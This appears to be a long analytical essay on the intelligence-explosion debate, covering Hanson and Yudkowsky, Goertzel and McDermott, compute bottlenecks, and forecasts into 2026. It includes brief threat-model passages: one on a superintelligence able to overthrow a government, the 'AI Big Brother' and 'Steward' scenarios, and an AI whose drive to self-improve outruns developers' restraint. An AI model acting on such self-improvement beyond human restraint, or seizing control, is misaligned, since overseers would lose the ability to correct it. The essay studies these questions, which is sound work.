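These companies show that a partly automated loop can run for decades without an explosion. But human engineers did much of the thinking, and their brains did not get faster. Piecemeal automation can also produce most of its speed-up near the end, because the remaining human work limits the pace. If machines do their share of a project almost instantly, the project goes ten times as fast when they do 90 percent of the work and 100 times as fast when they do 99 percent.

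### What economic growth can show

Peter Norvig objected at the 2007 Summit that the world economy showed no sign of acceleration. He cited steady growth of 1.6 percent a year and a steady rise in average life expectancy. The 1.6 percent figure fits growth in output per person, since total world output grew by about 3 percent a year over the century.

Kurzweil replied that his projections mostly concerned information technology, and added that economic statistics miss improvements in products. Bailey illustrates the point with an Apple II that had 48 kilobytes of memory and cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a new and far more powerful iMac cost $1,149. The criticism is only partly fair, because American statisticians had adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s, but free services such as web search still barely appeared in the figures.

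Nearly two decades later, the acceleration has still not appeared. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, while AI was proving famous conjectures in mathematics.

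One explanation is that ordinary jobs need abilities the models still lack. A reader who used AI at work every day told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw no sign of the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agreed that the models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

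The productivity figure is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the wider economy, but weak evidence about AI research, which employs few people and could speed up enormously before national statistics changed much.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In November 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began a long debate on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, and "foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few events in history would compare with it. They disagreed mainly about whether one project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

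Hanson argued that the world's economic growth rate had jumped only a few times, as with the arrival of farming and industry. If the next jump followed the same pattern, the transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as gradual, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. He did think innovation worked that way, but an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. His scenario therefore satisfies premise 6, except that the growth happens across the whole economy.

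To test the idea of a local takeoff, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It develops a set of tools that help improve one another and keeps the best ones secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work.

The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with early forms of video conferencing and the web. Engelbart had the right idea, a skilled team and a long lead, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

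Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart do much better.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when firms buy from each other, share technical standards and learn each other's secrets. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

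Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. The team could build better tools, but its members still had the same brains.

Yudkowsky's precedent for self-improvement was the first molecule that copied itself. Before that, a star that burned longer did not pass that trait on to other stars. The molecule made imperfect copies, some of which copied themselves better, so each success became the starting point for the next search. There were no other replicators for it to exchange improvements with, and all life on Earth descends from it. He argued that nobody could have predicted this by extending earlier trends. He applied the same reasoning to Moore's law, expecting progress to outpace it once much faster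 minds did the designing.

This is a strong reply to anyone who extends old growth rates into a future with different designers, but a weaker one on the question of where self-improvement would happen. The first replicator had no competitors, whereas an AI project has rivals with similar knowledge and hardware. If those rivals can copy the project's methods, they will speed up too.

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. He reported that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10 percent. Hanson used "hand-coded" to mean an AI that programmers design directly, as opposed to an emulation of a scanned human brain, which he expected to come first. Today's systems fit neither description because they acquire most of their abilities through training, so the two estimates don't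 apply directly to them.

Hanson still held this view in 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that most progress is not "lumpy", meaning that it does not come in a few large jumps. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives, for instance, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that the Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was not an unusual one by the standards of the previous 70 years of computing.

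Hanson also said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong. His account of how progress happens has been more accurate. Since 2019 several companies have released a long series of improved models, and none has kept a large lead for long.

A local takeoff still has defenders. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a new kind of AI, different from language models, that could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A small team could complete that research before anyone noticed. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual and that language models developed very differently.

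Whether a project keeps its lead may depend on how well it protects its work from theft. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

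### Three feedback loops

Hanson and Yudkowsky may have been describing different processes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that differ in speed and in who would control them. The paper measures progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
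|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research on better chips | Many months to introduce and produce them | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A hundred-thousandfold |

Davidson and colleagues call these estimates very rough and do not account for obstacles such as regulation and war. They expect AI to automate the loops in this order, with each new loop adding to those already running. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for the first two loops together and about 90 percent for all three, so the most likely kind of explosion also has the longest delays.

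The loops would also run in different places. The owner of the most chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion, and if it went far enough, a single company could get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky pictured something close to this. Hanson's picture is closer to an explosion that needs all three loops and so depends on mines, power stations and factories in many countries.

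Mixed outcomes are also possible. In the "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold, then slows down, and further rapid progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in the other loops.

They consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited, training takes months, and even a model with very aggressive assumptions gives a takeoff of months. They add that recent language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older debate, and no superintelligence had followed. But improvements made after the initial training can be much quicker. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might eventually double every day, about 100 times the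 recent pace. They compare this to fruit flies, whose population, and so the number of working brains, can double in roughly a day.

A six-month takeoff would be "hard" by the usual definition, but Bostrom would call it only "moderate", because his "fast" takeoff lasts minutes to days, as *Superintelligence 6* explains. Some arguments about hard takeoff are therefore partly about what counts as "hard".

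### Whether experiments need more computing power

A software explosion has to run on existing hardware. Suppose a company's computers can complete 5,000 large experiments a year. Ten thousand AIs doing research can think of more experiments than a hundred humans, but the computers will still complete only 5,000 a year.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power. Economists often use a formula like this one for the pace of progress:

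pace = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*L* is research labour and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Both start at 1, so the pace also starts at 1. The higher *ρ* is, the more easily one can replace the other. If labour grows while computing power stays fixed, the results are:

| *ρ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 8 | 16 |
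| 0 (where the formula becomes √(*LC*)) | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 266 | No limit |

If *ρ* is negative, computing power limits the pace of research, though the limit may still be high. At 16 times the old pace, researchers would make 16 years of progress in one year.

The 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but two versions of its model led to opposite conclusions. Labour could easily replace computing power in one version, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models.

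Better researchers can learn more with the same chips by choosing more promising experiments, stopping failures early and testing ideas on small models. If they halve the computing power an experiment needs, they can run twice as many. But small tests can mislead, because some methods help only at a large scale.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the newer rate, that quarterly total would grow a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. Hall allowed ten years for a thousandfold increase, but he meant faster machines at the same price, while part of today's growth comes from buying more chips.

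In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and expected this growth to slow. Neither figure amounts to an explosion, but if a shortage of computing power is the only thing preventing one, that shortage is easing every year.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

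Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, has long been among the more cautious forecasters who take an intelligence explosion seriously. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

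Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicted AIs that could beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. But both agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needed a plan either way.

Other forecasts that month were closer to Kokotajlo's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argued that automated research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Smith (2026) notes in *Does it really matter if there’s an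 intelligence explosion?* that the writer Ramez Naam had argued in September that no explosion was imminent.

Erdil's timeline has become much shorter. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected AGI to take another three decades. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* estimates 30 to 35 years or more before AI would substantially speed up economic growth. These forecasts concern different milestones, so the size of the change is uncertain, but 2040 is only 14 years away.

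A 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 is compatible with a median of 2040 for full automation, because an explosion could happen mainly in software, while full automation also requires machines that can do physical work. If Davidson and colleagues are right about the order, AI research could speed up years before robots and factories do.

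## Futures with AGI but no explosion: McDermott and Goertzel

In 2006 and 2007 the argument about an intelligence explosion also reached *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main academic journals. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, criticised Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Ben Goertzel responded to both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Goertzel took the singularity seriously, but he also described futures in which people build AGI and no explosion follows.

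### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil extended past growth in computing to forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Goertzel summarised the reasoning for the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that on Kurzweil's forecast, an ordinary computer would have roughly the capability of a human brain by 2029, and software would catch up. By 2045, a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species.

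Kurzweil made a similar case to leading AI researchers in July 2006, in a talk on why they could be confident that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, noted that he advised studying technology trends because successful invention depends on timing. Kurzweil acknowledged that children still outperformed machines.

The second date requires much faster growth than the first. If a laptop matches one brain in 2029 and about eight billion in 2045, laptop capability must double 33 times in 16 years, about once every six months. At one doubling every 18 months, the laptop of 2045 would match only about 1,600 people. Goertzel nevertheless thought 2045 was too late. He told Kurzweil at the time that progress would speed up more than the book allowed for, because a human-level AGI could revise its own code and build itself new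 hardware.

### McDermott's three criticisms

Proulx (2007), who summarised Goertzel's article, lists three criticisms by McDermott. The first is that Kurzweil gave no proof that a singularity was coming. Goertzel partly agreed, calling Kurzweil too confident and suggesting that he should have given confidence intervals with his dates. This response is sensible because a forecaster cannot prove a prediction about future inventions but can show how uncertain it is.

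Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 now looks good, and Goertzel told Shapira that the book was "remarkably accurate in the big picture". This supports the claim that AGI is near, but even a correct date would not show that an explosion follows.

McDermott's second criticism was that people could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence. Kurzweil's route to AGI was to scan brains, run them as emulations, study the emulations and then build systems that could improve themselves. McDermott was right that scanning and emulating a brain does not give researchers the understanding they need to build such systems. Still, an emulation would be easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could change one connection, rerun the same test and restore the original if the change did harm.

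If nobody ever worked out how to improve the emulations, the future would have human-level AI but no intelligence explosion. People could copy the emulated minds and run them faster, but the minds' designs would stay the same. Chalmers would call this a speed explosion at most.

Goertzel proposed connecting learning programs to characters in online virtual worlds, a route that did not depend on scanning brains. In Second Life, a virtual world popular in 2007, talking parrots would learn language from the people they met, and each parrot would develop its own knowledge and habits. Characters in human form, such as babies, could explore more widely. They would lack humans' inborn biases but would have thousands of teachers. He thought this approach could work sooner than full brain emulation.

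Developers took neither route and built capable language models without fully understanding them. McDermott's distinction between copying and understanding is therefore sound, but it turned out to be a weak objection to AGI.

The third criticism was that machines could not increase their abilities without limit. This is almost certainly true, and it counts against Hall's "universality" as well as against Kurzweil, but it counts against an explosion only if the limit is close to the human level. Goertzel considers a limit that low absurd. He told Shapira that nobody thinks the cheetah is the fastest runner physics allows, and that there is no more reason to think evolution produced the greatest possible intelligence.

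McDermott returned to the subject in 2012, in a response to Chalmers's article on the singularity. This time he appealed to P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Such problems would stay hard for a superintelligence. But McDermott accepted the reply that an explosion requires only that machines greatly outperform humans, who face the same hard problems.

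### Goertzel's scenarios

Goertzel thought the long-term future of AGI was too uncertain for a single forecast. He recommended scenario analysis, in which people describe several specific futures for a complicated system and work out the details of each. He wanted AI researchers, technology pundits, and social and business leaders to do this together.

His article named nine kinds of scenario. Several of them, including one named after Skynet, the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films, are mainly about how a superhuman AI would treat people. Five matter for the inference from AGI to an explosion:

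| Scenario | Does AGI arrive? | Does an explosion follow? | Is it a counterexample to "AGI implies an explosion"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | No | No | No |
| Steady incremental progress | Possibly, by small steps | No | Yes, if AGI arrives |
| AGI-based singularity | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Big Brother, in which an AGI holds back further development | Yes | No, while the restraint lasts | Yes |
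| Singularity Steward, in which an AGI supervises further development | Yes | Perhaps, under supervision | Only if the supervision prevents it |

The dead-end scenario contains no AGI, so it is compatible with the claim that AGI would lead to an explosion. The steady-progress and Big Brother scenarios, however, would be impossible once AGI existed if AGI strictly implied an explosion. By treating both as plausible, Goertzel conceded that AGI does not logically imply an explosion.

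He could still think an explosion likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance to a dead end, 20 percent to AGI with steady progress, 10 percent to AGI under restraint and 40 percent to an explosion. AGI arrives in 70 percent of these futures, so the chance of an explosion given AGI is 40/70, or about 57 percent. The argument is then about how large these probabilities are, which a list of scenarios does not show.

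In the Big Brother scenario, an AGI would probably have to be well above the human level to stop every laboratory in the world from building something stronger. If it reached that level by improving itself, at least part of an explosion would already have happened. A human-level AGI backed by governments could avoid this, but then the governments would be doing much of the restraining.

### A childlike AGI and an expert one

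Goertzel's later statements seem to contradict each other. In October 2010 he criticised the Singularity Institute in an essay on the website of the IEET, an emerging-technology think tank. He wrote that a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had "very obviously demonstrated general intelligence at the level of a highly intelligent human". In an online comment from the same period, he wrote that the first human-level AGIs would not remake themselves because "they won't be smart enough to do that!" Yet in March 2011 he and Richard Loosemore argued that the "first AGI" would be able to start an explosion.

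Goertzel's two positions on premise 1 don't contradict each other, because they concern different machines. In his comment, he rejected the premise for an early AGI, which he compared to a toddler. He accepted it in the 2011 essay, which used "first AGI" to mean a machine that could compete with the best human minds and understand its own design.

Goertzel's 2010 plan was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, and robot maids and butlers, and study how they behaved. People would decide only afterward whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to keep dangerous technology in check. If an artificial toddler could set off a hard takeoff, the research meant to inform that decision would itself be dangerous.

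Goertzel had a stake in the answer because he was building AGI. The Singularity Institute and his company Novamente had jointly provided the first funding for his OpenCog project in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010 some of the institute's supporters were telling him that they hoped OpenCog would fail.

One critic answered that toddlers do turn themselves into adults, and with biological brains. This objection is stronger than it sounds, because Goertzel himself accepted that nearly all learning involves some self-modification and that the two are hard to separate. A toddler eventually learns to do an adult's job without redesigning its brain. If a childlike AGI could do the same, it would eventually become an expert without needing to rewrite itself first.

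Goertzel's distinction gives a reason to expect a delay before an explosion, but not to expect that an explosion will never come. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the machine can learn. People would have time to study a childlike AGI that needed twenty years of teaching, but not one that needed only a weekend, after which its developers could copy the trained result.

### Why Loosemore and Goertzel thought an explosion probable

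In their 2011 IEET essay, Loosemore and Goertzel dated the start of an explosion to the day a well-qualified AGI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". They set aside whether anyone could build such a machine, so their claim was conditional, like premises 2 to 6.

They also limited how far the explosion had to go, arguing only for machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human. They took this mainly to mean discovering things 100 to 1,000 times as fast. That limit avoids McDermott's objection to growth without limit, because a thousandfold increase takes only ten doublings.

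As an illustration, they wrote that a researcher working 1,000 times as fast could go from school physics to relativity in a day. Einstein left school in 1896 and published the special theory in 1905, so the same work at that speed would take a little over three days, which doesn't change their point.

They were much less strict about speed. They wrote that even a climb that took a century would be "an explosion of sorts". Growing a thousandfold in a century requires growth of about 7 percent a year, which is fast for an economy but slower than many technologies have improved. By this definition, some versions of Goertzel's steady-progress scenario would count as explosions. That makes the essay's conclusion easier to accept, but the essay then establishes less than most readers would expect from the word "explosion".

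The futurist Anders Sandberg had asked the Extropy mailing list in January 2011 what would most limit the speed at which intelligence could amplify itself. Loosemore and Goertzel went through his suggestions and added one of their own. Some of the answers were straightforward:

- **Money.** A working prototype would attract investment whatever the state of the economy, and governments might compete as they had in the space race.
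- **Hardware.** If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, developers could make perhaps hundreds of such machines but not a million within a couple of years. That would slow the early stages, until costs fell.
- **Bandwidth.** Separate AGIs could divide up the work and seldom have to wait for each other. Limited connections inside one AGI might restrict its working memory, but it could still become faster first.
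- **Quantum computing.** They saw no evidence that human thought depended on it. If it did, the explosion would have to wait for quantum computers.

They also considered the speed of light, which delays signals between distant parts of a machine. They answered that nerve signals are so slow that there is plenty of room for improvement. This answer holds up, because light travels about two million times as fast as a signal in the fastest nerve fibres. A machine that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person could therefore be about 2,000 times as wide as a brain without longer delays relative to its speed of thought. That is roughly 300 metres, wide enough for a large data centre.

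Their answers about software and experiments are weaker. They wrote that if an AGI found its own software too complex to improve, it could develop faster hardware instead. But they had already said that hardware research might involve slow experiments, so this answer works only if their answer about experiments does too.

In support of that answer, they argued that laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed. More scientists, they said, would surely find ways to experiment faster.

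The second point is reasonable, but the coincidence isn't strange. A well-run laboratory divides its budget so that another dollar would do as much good spent on people as on equipment, and is therefore short of both. Adding researchers alone would help only until equipment became the limit, and in AI research that limit may be computing power.

Loosemore's part in the essay is a little surprising, since he had argued on the AGI list that intelligent systems probably depend on mechanisms nobody can work out from their design. His argument is consistent with the essay if the AGI experiments on its software or simply runs faster.

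The essay was inconsistent about its certainty. Early on, it warned of "irreducible uncertainty" and of conclusions that seem too firm, but it ended by saying that the step from an expert AGI to an explosion should not be in serious doubt. Its own example supports the earlier warning. The first AGI might take two months or five years to double its intelligence. At a constant pace, ten doublings would then take 20 months or 50 years.

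### The scenarios in 2026

The dead end does not describe the years since 2007, though it looked plausible for some time. In 2011 Loosemore and Goertzel called investment in AGI "noticeably weak", but they correctly expected a boom like the one that drove the internet in the late 1990s. Goertzel had said in talks around 2007 that human-level AGI was ten years away "if we really, really try". He told Shapira that the world did not try until ChatGPT appeared, which explains the missed date but also makes the prediction almost impossible to test.

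So far, the record looks most like steady incremental progress, with unusually large steps. No company has kept a large lead, and the wider economy has not accelerated. But the first few doublings of an explosion could look the same.

If the models of 2026 count as AGI, then AGI has arrived without an immediate intelligence explosion. Goertzel thinks they do not count. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (October 2025), he wrote that scaled-up language models would not produce AGI, though he expected some combination of technologies to do so around 2029. He later told Shapira that the models were poor at creativity and several kinds of memory, and that they did not keep learning as a brain does, because developers train a model and then freeze it.

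The complaint about frozen models still applies, but after the mathematical proofs of late 2026 it is harder to maintain that the models aren't creative and only recombine what people fed into them.

Language models do not fit Goertzel's distinction between a childlike AGI and an expert one. He expected an AGI to develop roughly as a person does, learning continually and becoming an expert last. Language models became experts in mathematics and programming while still lacking a toddler's ability to keep learning from each day's experience. Goertzel's plan to study harmless early AGIs before anyone built a capable one depended on AGIs developing in the same order as people.

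Goertzel offers a more useful test, quoted by IFLScience. He said an explosion becomes possible once a system can "design and write code well enough to improve upon itself" and then write the versions that follow. The models of 2026 partly meet this condition, though people still direct the work. A system could also meet it without causing an explosion, since Goertzel said only that one becomes possible.

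He now expects rapid progress after AGI, though not an overnight takeoff. He told Shapira that he expects a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months, and machines far above humans one or two years after that. He thinks rewriting its software alone should make an AGI ten to a hundred times as efficient, and better chips could add as much again. He would expect the first jump within a week, except that the AGI might be cautious about radically changing itself, as he would be if he could take a soldering iron to his own brain.

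Out of caution, the machine improves itself more slowly than it could. Competition could end this restraint. Goertzel worried that rival American and Chinese AIs might each have to upgrade as fast as possible to stay ahead of the other.

Goertzel has been more sceptical that people will restrain themselves. His 2010 plan included a possible pause, but he wrote in the same essay that humanity was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". By 2025 he considered a halt "next to impossible". When Shapira asked whether he would double or halve the speed of everyone's AI research, he chose to double it because he believed his own group would reach AGI first. That belief is a poor basis for policy because every competing group can hold it, though at most one can be right.

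His scepticism about the prospects for restraint is partly out of date. Christiano has called for a pause, and in 2026 people inside the leading companies also proposed slowing development. Restraint is therefore now a serious proposal, although AI development continues. Under these proposals, humans would do the restraining, unlike in Goertzel's Big Brother and Steward scenarios. An agreement among developers might not hold back an AI with the drive to improve itself that Omohundro predicted.

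## What each camp counted as evidence

The people who argued about an intelligence explosion in 2007 wanted the answer for different purposes, so they set different standards of proof. A charity can reasonably prepare for a danger that has a 5 percent chance of happening, but a scholar will not accept a claim as established at that probability. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the case was good enough.

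| Camp | Aim | Stake | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (Yudkowsky) | Make sure that smarter-than-human AI is friendly to people | Donations, and the institute's reason to exist | Arguments from first principles, evolution and the history of technology |
| AGI builders (Goertzel, Voss, Loosemore) | Build an AGI | Funding, and years of work on their own designs | Their designs and their theories of the mind |
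| Economists (Hanson) | Forecast how AI would change the world | Standing among other academics | Past growth rates and comparable cases |
| Mainstream AI researchers (Norvig, McDermott) | Solve narrower problems | The reputation of a field that had promised too much before | Working programs, and the record of past forecasts |
| Cultural critics (Carrico) | Keep debate about technology democratic and focused on the present | Attention for present-day political causes | The language and behaviour of the people making the claims |

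Having a stake in a claim is a reason for others to check it, but does not show that it is false. Goertzel once estimated that $5 million would be enough to create a singularity from Novamente's existing design. He needed the money, but the failure of his earlier company, Webmind, was a better reason to doubt the figure.

None of the builders had an AGI, so they could not settle the matter with results. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Bailey heard about IBM's Joshua Blue, which was meant to match a three-year-old child, and CCortex, a simulation of 20 billion neurons by the company Artificial Development. Voss asked the audience to imagine AIs doing the work of 100,000 scientists on ageing, day and night, which was a reason to want AGI but not evidence that anyone could build it.

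Norvig, from the mainstream camp, reviewed failed forecasts. In a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, a library holds a few billion pages, and only one person at a time can search it, waiting tens of seconds for an answer. Twenty years after the book came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of people at once in tenths of a second. The example shows that forecasts are unreliable, but Clarke was wrong because he underestimated progress.

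The main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on long-term questions about AI in 2008 and 2009. Its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion.

### Hanson's request to the mailing lists

In November 2007 Robin Hanson asked the AGI and SL4 lists for the best arguments for rapid progress in AI. *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, had invited him to write for a special issue on the singularity. After ten years as an AI researcher, he expected very slow progress towards hand-coded AI, and he guessed that brain emulation would succeed first if it became feasible within a century. He was more interested in arguments that "can or should convince a wide academic audience" than in what had convinced the list members.

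Richard Loosemore replied that AI had progressed slowly because researchers thought like mathematicians instead of experimenting. He wrote that they had "an almost theological aversion" to the idea that they might need to learn a great deal of cognitive science. If enough people took up his approach, he wrote, the previous fifty years would be no guide to how fast the field would progress. He added that without this theory he would side with the sceptics.

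This was a poor answer to the question Hanson had asked. To accept it, academics would first have to agree that they had rejected it because of bias, and much of the supporting research was still under way. Later that month another member of the AGI list, Rogers (2007), told Loosemore that "Proving your viability is *your* job". Rogers thought anyone clever enough to create an AGI could also work out how to win support under the existing rules.

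Yudkowsky avoided giving a date and argued only that AI would come before brain emulation. He could not think of a case in which engineers had first reproduced something useful in nature by copying its fine details without understanding how it worked. Cars, for example, do not copy the biochemistry of horses. He wrote that people in 1890 could easily imagine a machine that flew just like a bird but had trouble imagining any other kind. He thought brain emulation seemed plausible for the same reason, and warned that "You cannot use ignorance as if it were positive knowledge."

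Hanson (2007), in *What best evidence for fast AI?*, replied that comparing when two technologies will arrive does give a date for one if the other already has a date. If brain emulation has an even chance of arriving by 2070 and AGI is certain to come first, then AGI has at least an even chance of arriving by 2070.

He also conceded that he knew of no important biological example, but pointed out that people often copy complicated things they do not understand, as when they record music, move software between computers, or imitate the procedures of successful organisations. In these cases only the behaviour of the copy matters. He argued that cars and horses are a poor comparison because a car does not have to reproduce anything the horse's brain computes.

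Both men were partly right. As Yudkowsky expected, AI became highly capable before anyone emulated a human brain. But developers built it by training models to reproduce patterns in human writing, without understanding how people produce that writing. This is closer to Hanson's examples of copying than to the engineering Yudkowsky had in mind.

The whole exchange was about when AGI would arrive. Neither Loosemore nor Yudkowsky gave Hanson any reason to think that an AGI, once built, would improve itself. This was easy to miss because Hanson used "singularity" to mean rapid and large social change caused by AI of at least human level, and Loosemore wrote of a "singularity-class AGI". A reader whom Loosemore persuaded that AGI was ten years away might have concluded that an explosion was too, although nobody had argued for that step.

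Hanson and Yudkowsky did argue about that step a year later, in a 2008 debate they republished as a book, but neither convinced the other. After they debated again in person, a commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested that many listeners had moved towards complete uncertainty because they were hearing the other side's arguments for the first time. The commenter thought nobody had a clearly correct model "with slots for evidence", meaning one that shows which facts to look up and how each would change the answer. The exchange between McDermott and Goertzel had the same weakness, since McDermott asked for proof and Goertzel offered scenarios.

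By 2019 Hanson could name some facts that would change his mind. He told AI Impacts that he would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, especially evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. He also suggested tracking how many American jobs machines had taken over. He was still asking whether the case for AI risk should convince outsiders.

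### Carrico and the charge of religion

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, thought the technical argument was a distraction. In *Still More on Superlativity*, a blog post of 28 September, Carrico (2007) used "superlative" for talk that treats technology as a force of its own and gives it "a kind of sublime significance". He argued that such talk borrows religious imagery, serves religious needs such as a search for deeper meaning, and encourages uncritical belief and a craving for authority. He did not deny that technology would bring large changes.

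Carrico's main concern was political. He thought stories about distant machines drew attention away from the technologies people were already struggling over, and made it harder for the public to have a say in them. When his critics asked for technical objections, he compared them to monks debating how many angels fit on a pinhead. Such a debate might be clever and have its own experts, he argued, but an outsider could judge what kind of debate it was without joining it.

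Nick Tarleton, whom the post had answered, agreed in the comments that religious-sounding ideas are usually wrong, but wrote that "reality is under no obligation to always conform" to that rule. If a small group with modest resources could build a powerful AGI, social movements would have little influence over the result. Whether a small group could do so is a technical question that could not be answered from Carrico's account of its members' psychology.

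Tarleton was right about the logic, but Carrico made a better guess about who would build advanced AI, doubting that a marginal subculture could do it alone. One of his opponents came to agree in part, accepting in *Superlative Summary* (2007), a list of points of agreement and disagreement on Carrico's blog that October, that futurists tended to underestimate how much major technologies depend on large corporations, universities and governments. Large companies did build the leading models, although some people from the AGI circle ended up working at those companies.

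The same opponent, an anonymous graduate student, had earlier asked the critics what progress in AI would justify serious work on safety. The student suggested several possibilities:

- translation better than that of 90 percent of human translators
- computer vision better than people's at recognising objects
- proofs of major open problems in mathematics that people can understand
- a medical system that plans and carries out a patient's whole treatment, including surgery
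- a simulated mouse brain that controls a mouse's body normally

A reader called jfehlinger, who shared Carrico's view, answered the first four with "Yeah, those'd be pretty interesting developments." This was one of the few times anyone in the dispute agreed in advance on what would count as evidence. AI has since produced the mathematical proofs, and it matched people at classifying photographs years earlier. Surgery is probably the furthest off, since AI still lags at physical work. By jfehlinger's standard, the subject now deserves attention. Everything on the list is evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but none of it shows how fast AI could improve itself.

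The last evidence the student suggested was a learning system that most computer scientists agreed would reach human level in every field within five years. The student offered it to show that anyone who waited for evidence that strong would have too little time left to prepare.

The two also disagreed about how to treat an unlikely event. jfehlinger accepted that people were right to discuss nuclear weapons in 1939, but only because physicists had already shown that fission was possible. The student replied that the human brain shows that intelligence is possible, though many more engineering steps remained. If 90 percent of new HIV drugs fail in trials, a company should pay up to $100 million for a drug that would be worth $1 billion if it were certain to work.

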